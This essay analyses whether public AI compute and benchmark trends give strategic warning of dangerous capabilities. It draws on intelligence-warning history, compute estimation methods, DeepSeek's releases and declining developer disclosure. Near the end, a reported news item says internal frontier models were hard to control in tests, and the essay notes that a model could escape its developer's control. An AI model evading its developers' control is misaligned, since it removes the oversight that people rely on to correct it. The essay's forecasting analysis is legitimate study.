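# Do public AI scaling trends give strategic warning of dangerous capabilities?

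## What strategic warning is, and the claim that AI supplies it in public

In military intelligence, strategic warning means notice, early enough for a government to prepare, that the level or kind of a threat is changing. It need not give the time, place or form of any one event. Governments have usually sought it through secret sources such as codebreakers, agents and spy planes, and attacks have still often surprised them. Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) gives this warning in public. Companies and researchers publish a good deal about how much computing power goes into AI systems and how well the systems do on tests, and anyone can plot those figures and extend the trends. If the trends are reliable, an AI system that could break into a power grid's computers, or help someone make a dangerous virus, should not surprise anyone who has followed them. Older cases in which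 warning failed or nearly failed help in judging this claim, because warning in those cases required more than having the information.

### Pearl Harbor, Cuba and the Soviet bomb

The best-known study of a failed warning is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. She asked why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the US government even though it was reading Japan's diplomatic mail. Her main answer, quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), was that the government had enough relevant materials but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

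Wohlstetter distinguished signals from noise, and the field still uses her terms. She defined them in a 1965 essay reprinted in CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967), a training volume for intelligence officers. A signal is evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent evidence, much of it pointing the wrong way, that tends to hide the signals.

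The signals of 1941 came from many sources. American cryptographers had broken Japan's most important diplomatic code and usually read messages before the intended recipients did. They could not read the military codes, but the navy tracked Japanese warships by their radio call signs. Japan changed the call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, which was itself a cause for alarm. The Americans had not worked out the new set by 7 December. Observers in Chinese and Southeast Asian ports radioed in what they saw. British intelligence passed on leads, and the Japanese press announced, in increasingly violent language, that Japan meant to expand southward.

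There was just as much noise. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence suggested that the target could be Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, earlier false alarms had lowered the country's guard, and American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter found that some messages later read as plain warnings of an air raid on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few did not even fit such a raid. She compared the historian to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then finds the clues easy to spot. False alarms also do harm outside war. After an earthquake near Alaska, a tidal wave caught some Californian towns unprepared despite timely warnings, which had sounded like many earlier ones that no wave had followed.

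Japan also kept some of the best evidence off paper. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook that began as a classified manual in the 1970s, Cynthia Grabo notes that the Japanese navy's war plan of 5 November set out the attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia in full but left out Pearl Harbor. Commanders passed on that part of the order by word of mouth.

Cuba in 1962 is a useful comparison because the information was about as good and the result much better. Navy aircraft watched the ships going in and out. High-altitude U-2 planes photographed the island every two weeks, and every week from September. Refugees, agents and European correspondents sent reports, and Fidel Castro spoke on television almost constantly. Between 31 August and 12 October, Kenneth Keating, a senator from New York, gave ten Senate speeches about the Soviet build-up. Even so, American intelligence analysts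 judged in an estimate adopted on 19 September that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba (Davis 2003). In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) explained that the analysts had undertaken the estimate, and worked faster than usual, because reports showed a steep acceleration in Soviet deliveries of military supplies, so they had seen the trend but misjudged what it was leading to.

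Part of the reason was that individual reports were hard to interpret. A refugee's "missile" might be an anti-aircraft missile about 30 feet long, the 14-foot nose cone of a much larger weapon, the nearly 60-foot body of that weapon, or a fuel tank. The witness had usually seen it at night, on the move, through closed shutters. General Carroll, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, resolved the confusion with a guess. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later testified that Carroll had thousands of reports, and that three or four pieces of evidence gradually came together in his mind, including an anti-aircraft site in a rather unusual place. Analysts had already tested the same idea elsewhere on the island and found it wrong. Carroll asked for a photograph, and the flight of 14 October brought back the proof.

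That guess took shape during the 26 days between 18 September and the flight. In the essay that the CIA reprinted, Wohlstetter thought this was quick for an analyst and slow only compared with the Soviet crews, who were installing missiles throughout. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event it concerns. In Cuba, enough of it remained for President Kennedy to force the missiles out. At Pearl Harbor there was none, and a few hours might not have helped. General MacArthur, in the Philippines, knew of the attack on Hawaii at least nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached him, yet they found his planes parked wing-tip to wing-tip.

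In both cases the hard question was what an adversary intended. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, was instead a surprise about a technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, class it as a surprise of timing: the bomb came years earlier than American intelligence had estimated, and the shock helped push the United States toward thermonuclear weapons. The Americans had shown in 1945 that such a bomb worked, and there was little doubt that Moscow wanted one. But they could not see well how fast the Soviet programme was moving, because its ore, reactors and scientists were behind a closed border. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to AI, where observers also agree more readily on the direction of progress than on its timing.

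### Two kinds of warning

Davis, who had worked for the CIA in various roles since 1956, drew the distinction that matters most for AI, between tactical and strategic warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific event. Analysts look for evidence of who will strike, at what, when and how, so that the government can prevent the attack or limit the damage. Strategic warning concerns an important change in the level or character of a threat, and it comes well before there is evidence of any particular incident. Analysts rely on inference and describe the threat in general terms, which gives officials a reason to reassess how ready they are.

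Davis thought strategic warning was more neglected than tactical warning, and argued for it on the grounds that some tactical surprises are inevitable. A homeowner cannot know which night a burglar will come, but can still install lights to deter some burglars, locks to stop others, and an alarm to limit what the rest take. On this view, a warning should be judged by how much damage it helps prevent, and accurate prediction is only a means to that end. Davis cited intelligence scholars who argued that a prepared government that gets no notice of an attack will fare better than an unprepared one that does.

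Resources are finite and plausible threats are many, so strategic warning, about AI as about anything else, has to help officials choose which threats to prepare for. Warning of everything doesn't help them choose. Davis wanted analysts to put the most harmful dangers ahead of the most likely ones, and to back their warnings with signposts that would show whether a danger was growing or shrinking. He thought that without this discipline, strategic warning was hard to tell from worst-case speculation.

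Other specialists have distinguished strategic from tactical warning differently. Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who worked mostly on warning, regretted that strategic warning had no single accepted definition. Analysts in her field usually used it to mean the earliest possible warning, weeks or months ahead, while tactical warning meant what a front-line commander or a radar operator could see once the attackers were moving. Davis's version suits AI better because it depends on how specific the warning is and does not assume a military attack.

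Two of Grabo's conclusions apply whichever definition one uses. She took it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, who must also know that it is a warning. An analyst's private conviction does not count, and neither does an ominous phrase deep in a long report, of the kind that agencies later cite to show they foresaw what happened. By this standard, a graph on a research group's website, however accurate, is at most raw material for a warning.

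Her other conclusion was that strategic warning is a forecast that an attack is probable, whether or not it is imminent. She ranked analysts' judgments by how far to trust them. Analysts have a good and sometimes excellent chance of judging correctly whether an adversary is preparing to attack. It is harder to tell whether the preparations are complete, and harder still to tell when they will be. The date of the attack is the least reliable judgment. Grabo called any precise date a guess and advised giving a range if a policymaker insisted.

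A correct warning about Laos lost much of its effect within two months because readers still expected a date. In the first week of October 1969, American analysts forecast a major offensive there after watching North Vietnamese troops move toward the Plaine des Jarres unusually early in the season. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it, although they still believed it, because readers had begun to question a prediction that had not come true. They resumed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February, four months after the first forecast. Anyone who warns for years that AI is becoming dangerous faces the same problem.

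Grabo also distinguished indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step that an adversary would be expected to take before attacking, and an indication is evidence that the step is under way. Analysts list indicators in advance because it is easier to pick out the significant facts once the outcome is known. For AI, the equivalent of an indicator would be a quantity chosen in advance because it should change before the danger arrives. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does something similar for the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Its list of indicators to watch includes measures of broad AI capability and tests specific to research work.

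### Why AI might be easier to see coming

Grabo remarked in passing that nobody can prove in advance that something will happen when it depends on people's decisions rather than on the laws of nature. The hope is, roughly, that AI progress depends more on something like natural laws. Companies still decide what to build and when, but the argument is that once they have decided how much to spend, the results follow regularities that outsiders can measure.

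A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. To train the model, a computer runs it over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the piece that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss is the model's average error in predicting text. For a single piece of text it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one in two gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model, counted in floating-point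 operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people want done, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score and compare models. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to give the loss from the compute, the number of parameters and the amount of data.

Unlike with Pearl Harbor, nobody is trying to hide the date. Japan left Hawaii out of its own written orders, but a company with a powerful new model generally wants customers and investors to hear about it. Companies do keep secrets, some of which matter a great deal, but hardly any company's plan depends on the world not knowing that AI is improving. AI progress also accumulates. Once one model has shown an ability, it stays available and the next developer starts from there, whereas a government can call off an invasion the night before and leave the analysts who predicted it looking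 foolish.

The most capable models also need very large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that take a long time to put up and use a great deal of electricity. Observers therefore have something to count before a model exists, which American analysts did not have in 1949. Once a model has been tested, its results are numerical. A benchmark score has a scale and can be graphed alongside scores from the previous five years, whereas a refugee's account of a long object on a truck has to be interpreted before it means anything.

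*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, shows the kind of analysis this makes possible. It tested whether a single straight trend fitted each of four measures of AI ability or whether progress had sped up. Three of the four showed an acceleration at about the time developers began to build "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. A single line best fitted the fourth, an index built from unusual programming tasks, possibly because these tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions for which developers had not been training their models. No analyst in 1941 could have run a similar test on Japanese intentions. But the result depended on the measure, and someone with only the programming index would have found no acceleration.

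People have also forecast AI progress from inputs such as compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an online forecasting project, summarizes earlier forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available, counting improvements in methods as extra compute. Cotra's median date was 2050. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg had each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The forecasts differ by over twenty years, but they all predict that AGI will arrive.

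*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes one of the bolder claims that AI gives warning, specifying both an ability and a year. It adds up the growth in compute, the gains from better algorithms and the gains from turning chatbots into more useful agents, then extrapolates these trends to conclude that models able to do the work of an AI researcher are strikingly plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner says that accepting this conclusion requires only believing in straight lines on a graph.

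Langan Riekhof and Lin are much more guarded. They write that surprise at the emergence of a technology is "less likely" now, given the information environment and an open system of innovation. They make this point in passing, about technology in general. Their main concern is that people will use existing technologies in ways nobody foresaw. Their example is the cheap camera drones sold to hobbyists and now used to drop grenades in Ukraine. They do think that scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of what is in development. But they add that it is hard to sort through all of it to find the developments that will matter most, a problem Wohlstetter also described.

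Their own case study shows that the problem can persist even when the evidence is public. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked the American policy community but not most AI researchers. Publications, patents and business activity had shown China's progress as it happened. But officials seldom talked to the researchers who followed it, and they assumed that China could not compete because American export controls had cut it off from the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers got around part of this difficulty by tailoring their software closely to their hardware. The people who needed the signals did not receive them, which by Grabo's axiom means that there was no warning. The case is also awkward for anyone who wants to forecast from compute, because the officials were already predicting abilities from inputs when they trusted the theory that a country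 without the best chips could not build a leading model.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that AI gives warning in public is usually made in a sentence or two, and people can agree or disagree with it without being clear about what it assumes. It depends on something like these six premises.

1. Outsiders can see the inputs that go into AI systems, and the systems themselves.
2. The inputs fix a model's loss in a lawful way, so that someone who knows the compute, the size of the model and the amount of data can work out the loss before training starts.
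3. From the loss, or directly from compute, forecasters can foresee the particular abilities that a model will have.
4. Forecasters can extend the curves of past benchmark scores forward in time.
5. Those curves track danger, so that when scores rise, the harm that someone could do with the model, or that the model could do, rises too.
6. The people who can act get the warning in time, and they act on it.

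The premises support two ways to forecast what models will be able to do. The first, which relies on premises 2 and 3 together, starts with spending and chips, calculates the loss, and infers capabilities from it. The second, which relies on premise 4, extrapolates from past benchmark scores without using spending, chips or loss. Either method can fail without the other failing. A scaling law might hold perfectly without showing when a model will learn to find flaws in software, and benchmark scores might follow a straight line for years although nobody can explain why. Both methods also depend on the remaining premises.

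The argument also has a weak and a strong version, and much of the disagreement about it is between people who have different versions in mind. The weak version is that the threat is rising, so governments should prepare. The strong version is that a particular ability will arrive at about a particular time. Suppose that models score 60 on some test today, that the score rises by *r* points a year, and that real danger begins at a score of *D*. The danger is then (*D* − 60)/*r* years away, which is three years if *D* is 90 and *r* is 10. If we know only that *D* is between 80 and 100 and *r* is between 7.5 and 15, the danger could be anywhere from sixteen months to more than five years away. The strong version therefore requires good estimates of both numbers, while the weak version requires only that *r* is above zero and that there is a *D* somewhere ahead.

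The weak version needs only loose forms of four premises. Outsiders must see enough to tell which way things are going (1), the curves must keep rising at whatever speed (4), danger must generally rise with them (5), and somebody must listen (6). Premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary, because even if the scaling laws turned out to be wrong tomorrow, the scores of the past several years would still be a reason to prepare. The weak version also holds despite disagreements over timing, such as 2050 versus the late 2020s, since there is something to prepare for on either date.

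The strong version needs the same premises in much stricter forms. Seeing most systems doesn't help outsiders enough if the one that matters is still inside a company (1). Forecasters need at least one way to predict a particular ability and its date, either from the loss (2 and 3) or from a benchmark curve (4), and a benchmark curve has to measure the right ability and keep its shape. The link between score and harm has to be close enough to identify the score at which the danger starts (5). Acting on the warning (6) may be easier, because an official can do more with "automated break-ins within about two years" than with "growing risk". It may also be harder, because the predicted date can pass without the event and readers lose patience, as the Laos analysts found.

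By Davis's definitions, the strong version is no longer purely strategic warning. Davis counts a menacing weapons breakthrough among the specific events that tactical warning tries to catch in advance, so a forecast that names the ability and roughly the year is partly tactical. It means getting from public graphs nearly the kind of knowledge that Grabo, with secret sources and thirty years' practice, told her colleagues not to promise. The forecast could still be right, because her reason was that the timing of an attack depends on an enemy's choices and deceptions. If AI progress really is more regular than an enemy's decisions, its dates may be easier to predict.

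The weak version, by contrast, may be true but of little use. An official who hears that AI is becoming more dangerous still does not know whether to spend money on hospitals' computer security, on screening orders for synthetic DNA or on replacing old encryption, which have different budgets and lead times. Strategic warning in Davis's sense has to include at least which kinds of danger are growing fastest, and establishing that already requires some of premise 3 or a benchmark for each kind. The Cuba estimate of September 1962 is a precedent, because US analysts knew that Soviet arms deliveries were rising steeply but needed to know what was in the crates.

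## How much of AI development outsiders can see

Premise 1 covers both the inputs to AI systems and the systems themselves, and outsiders can see the inputs much better. Of these inputs, they can measure compute best. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) explains that new algorithms and data are hard to track, but compute is "unusually quantifiable". Outsiders can often estimate how much compute went into a model even when the developer has not disclosed it.

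### Estimating a model's compute

One method starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, by the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (their utilisation), and by the length of the training run. OpenAI trained an image model called ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chips, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second. At a utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to

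2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Outsiders often have to guess utilisation, the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. This share is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists rates for large language models from about 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 to over 50 percent for carefully tuned systems. A wrong guess can therefore make an estimate of training compute wrong by a factor of two.

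The other method counts the operations directly. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

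6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³.

The two methods tend to agree when a developer has published enough detail to use both. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI's two estimates differed by about 7 percent. Missing details make the estimates less certain. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model on one V100 GPU for a week, but they didn't report the numerical precision of the arithmetic, which alone can change the compute estimate by up to a factor of four.

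Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, sorts estimates of training compute into three grades. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the best estimates, 10 of the middling ones and 31 of the speculative ones, with 90 percent confidence. Even a model as important as GPT-4 is in the speculative group, because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of 3 equals eight months of growth, a factor of 10 equals seventeen months, and a factor of 31 equals just over two years. Errors of that size would make a forecast based on one model unreliable, though a trend line through dozens of models can still be sound if the errors fall on both sides of it.

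When Epoch AI has no other evidence of how much compute a model was trained with, it estimates the amount from benchmark scores. It finds models with similar scores and known compute, and assumes that the unknown model used about as much. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The method is reasonable for filling a gap in a database, but its estimates are useless for testing whether compute predicts ability, because they were derived from ability. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of any analysis of that question.

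### The growth of compute since 2012

OpenAI's 2018 analysis applied both methods to well-known AI systems of the previous six years. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI said past trends could not show how long this one would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon.

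The trend OpenAI reported in 2018 seems to have ended almost at once. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, an online note from 2021, compute for the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the old rate would have produced about ten doublings. Language models then replaced game-playing systems as the biggest users of compute, and growth since has been fast but below the 2018 rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. If compute had grown at roughly OpenAI's 2018 rate of tenfold a year from GPT-3 onwards, the 2025 figure would have been about eighty times higher still. People were right to treat the 2018 graph as a reason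 to prepare, but any dates they predicted from it were badly wrong.

Observers can also count chips and data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about equal to New York state's peak demand. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used for such comparisons.

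Data centres may be the most useful thing to watch for strategic warning, because they give lead time. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI follows the construction in satellite images and permit records. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Outsiders can see some Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

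A data centre's size sets only an upper limit on the computation done there, though. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, the run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or seven times as much as Grok 4. But a company could use anywhere from a tenth of the site to all of it, for one to nine months, so the total could vary ninetyfold. Most AI chips are not training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute for research, training and serving customers combined, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

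The trend also depends on companies' choices. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, and a board can quickly decide to stop increasing it. Someone who tracks compute can see a possible slowdown coming as well as further growth. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit developers should reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

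### Why laws use compute thresholds

Lawmakers have adopted compute as a measure for some of the same reasons. It is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford to reach it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to notify the European Commission and meet extra duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the European threshold and a three-hundredth of the Californian one. Training Grok 4 took about five times the Californian threshold.

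The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is used to flag models that deserve a closer look, although nothing in particular happens to a model at that level. More models cross it every year. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the threshold. Extending the trend, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate.

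Developers know their own compute, so a compute threshold works better for a regulator who can demand the figure than for an outsider who has to estimate it. For example, Claude 3 Opus was trained with an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure would lie between about 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵, and an outsider could not tell whether the model was above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

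### What a compute count misses

Developers can train more capable models with the same compute every year, because researchers find better algorithms. In *AI and Efficiency*, a sequel to the 2018 analysis, OpenAI measured how much less compute later systems needed to match earlier ones. In English-to-French translation, the transformer, a newer design, beat a system from three years earlier while using 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed eight times less compute than its predecessor AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level one year later. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability fell threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 2025 could be matched with about 10²⁵ in 2027, which is below California's threshold.

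The largest training run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet testers did not judge it much better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Those rivals use a lot of compute on experiments to learn which training recipes work before they start a large run. Even if outsiders could count the chips used for these experiments, they would not know what the researchers learned.

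Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. The second model gets much of its ability from the stronger one, but its compute total excludes the stronger model's training run, which may have been enormous. A small total for a new model may therefore mean that its developers are very efficient or that they distilled it from a stronger model.

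In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Developers do this after the model has learned to predict text, so the number of tokens in the original training data doesn't show how much reinforcement learning they did. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which depended on this technique, in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of fivefold a year to training compute since 2020. Someone who followed only that trend would have had no reason to expect capabilities to improve faster when they did.

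Finally, developers can use more compute when they run a model, which its training compute figure doesn't include. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion operations for a model the size of GPT-3. Writing a million tokens of reasoning before answering takes a thousand times as much compute as writing a thousand. A company can also run many copies at once. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two rates differ partly because running a model depends on memory and the connections between chips, which a count of FLOP leaves out.

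### DeepSeek in January 2025

The DeepSeek affair involved several of these problems at once. In December 2024 the Chinese company released a model called V3 with an unusually full account of how it had trained it, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone could do the sum:

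6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An outsider who knew only the model's total size would have estimated its training compute at eighteen times the correct figure. DeepSeek also reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is consistent with the correct figure if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and buying the chips.

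Hardly anyone outside the field took much notice until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the shock to American officials in the same category as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Americans had thought a satellite was possible, but were surprised that a country they considered backward launched one first.

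DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. It later said that all the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of what V3 had taken. V3 scored 39 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while R1 scored 80 percent, level with the reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. On a graph of training compute, V3 and R1 would appear at almost the same point. DeepSeek then used R1's outputs to train much smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on the same test. When the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, without using R1's outputs, the model scored 47 percent.

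Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 model fit an existing trend. He estimated that better algorithms and more efficient methods were cutting the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. On that view, V3's efficiency should not have shocked anyone who knew the trend, and the only novelty was that a Chinese company reached the next point on it.

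It is unclear whether outsiders could have known this. Their best comparison was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and reported training with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In DeepSeek's tests, V3, released five months later, did better on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. A fourfold yearly gain is less than a twofold gain over five months, so by this comparison V3 was far ahead of the trend. Amodei instead compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Both comparisons may be fair, since Llama had a plain design and was probably inefficient for its date. But Amodei's comparison, which makes V3 look ordinary, depends on a leading company's knowledge of its own costs, and he had an interest in the conclusion because he was arguing for tighter export controls on a competitor.

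The best public warning of R1 was V3 itself: a technical report and a set of scores that had been online for a month.

### What developers no longer publish

Outsiders could calculate V3's compute because DeepSeek had published the necessary figures. The leading American companies mostly don't publish theirs. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, outsiders lack both inputs to the 6 × parameters × tokens formula and one input to the hardware method. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

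Missing data can also look like a trend. The companies with the largest models have stopped reporting parameter counts, so the reported counts increasingly reflect other companies' models. Those counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and someone who extrapolated from them would conclude that models had stopped growing.

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their data to the effects of their products. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which scored poorly. Part of it comes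 from companies no longer disclosing information they used to publish. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its main model, but gave no such figure in 2025.

Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Only IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses and do not build frontier models, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. xAI scored 14, making it one of the two least transparent developers on the list. According to Stanford HAI, it shared nothing about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. xAI is also responsible for the largest known training run, Grok 4, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2.

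Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold technical details about their AI systems. ARI, an American policy group, thinks the clearest explanation is that these details are a competitive advantage and that disclosing them might also expose companies to lawsuits. It adds that even good documentation goes out of date, because companies keep changing their systems after describing them.

This does little damage to premise 1 as it applies to the general direction of inputs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics. Nobody can hide a gigawatt of electricity demand for long, either. The RAND researchers are much less hopeful about tracking what happens inside the companies.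 They think that outsiders who tried to infer from indirect signs how far AI had taken over AI research would do far worse than the companies' own monitoring.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Even complete disclosure about released models would leave out the unreleased ones. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts are strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but they don't show its compute, when OpenAI finished training it, or how good it is at other tasks, such as breaking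 into computers. OpenAI also chose the subject and date of the announcement. Mathematical results make the company look good and are mostly harmless, but a company has less reason to publicise a dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have restricted access to some of their models' findings in cryptography.

Seven weeks later, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Although the sources were anonymous,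 so many people at two rival companies are unlikely to be wrong about whether such models exist. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and outsiders have no score or date to plot on a graph.

Outsiders can still roughly estimate the delay between a model's completion and its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. It announced the scores of its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, almost four months later, and the model must have existed for some time before the announcement. Judging by these two cases, the best public model is probably three to nine months behind the best internal one. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is a gap of about 4 to 10 points. Two old cases are weak evidence for this range, and the recent reports suggest that the upper end is now the better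 guess.

A constant delay does little harm to a forecast. If the public curve is always six months late, its slope is still right, and a forecaster can subtract six months from every date. The forecast suffers more if the delay changes. Suppose it grows from three months to nine over a year. The public sees only six months of progress in that year, so the index rises by 7 points while the internal models gain 14. From outside, AI progress would seem to have slowed by half just when companies were finding their models too dangerous to release, and the curve would jump when they did release one.

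Whether the delay between a model's internal development and its release matters depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack generally has to use an available model, so tracking released models is the right way to watch for misuse by the public. But a model could escape its developer's control or be stolen by a foreign government as soon as it exists internally, which may be before any public warning.

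### What the disclosure laws add

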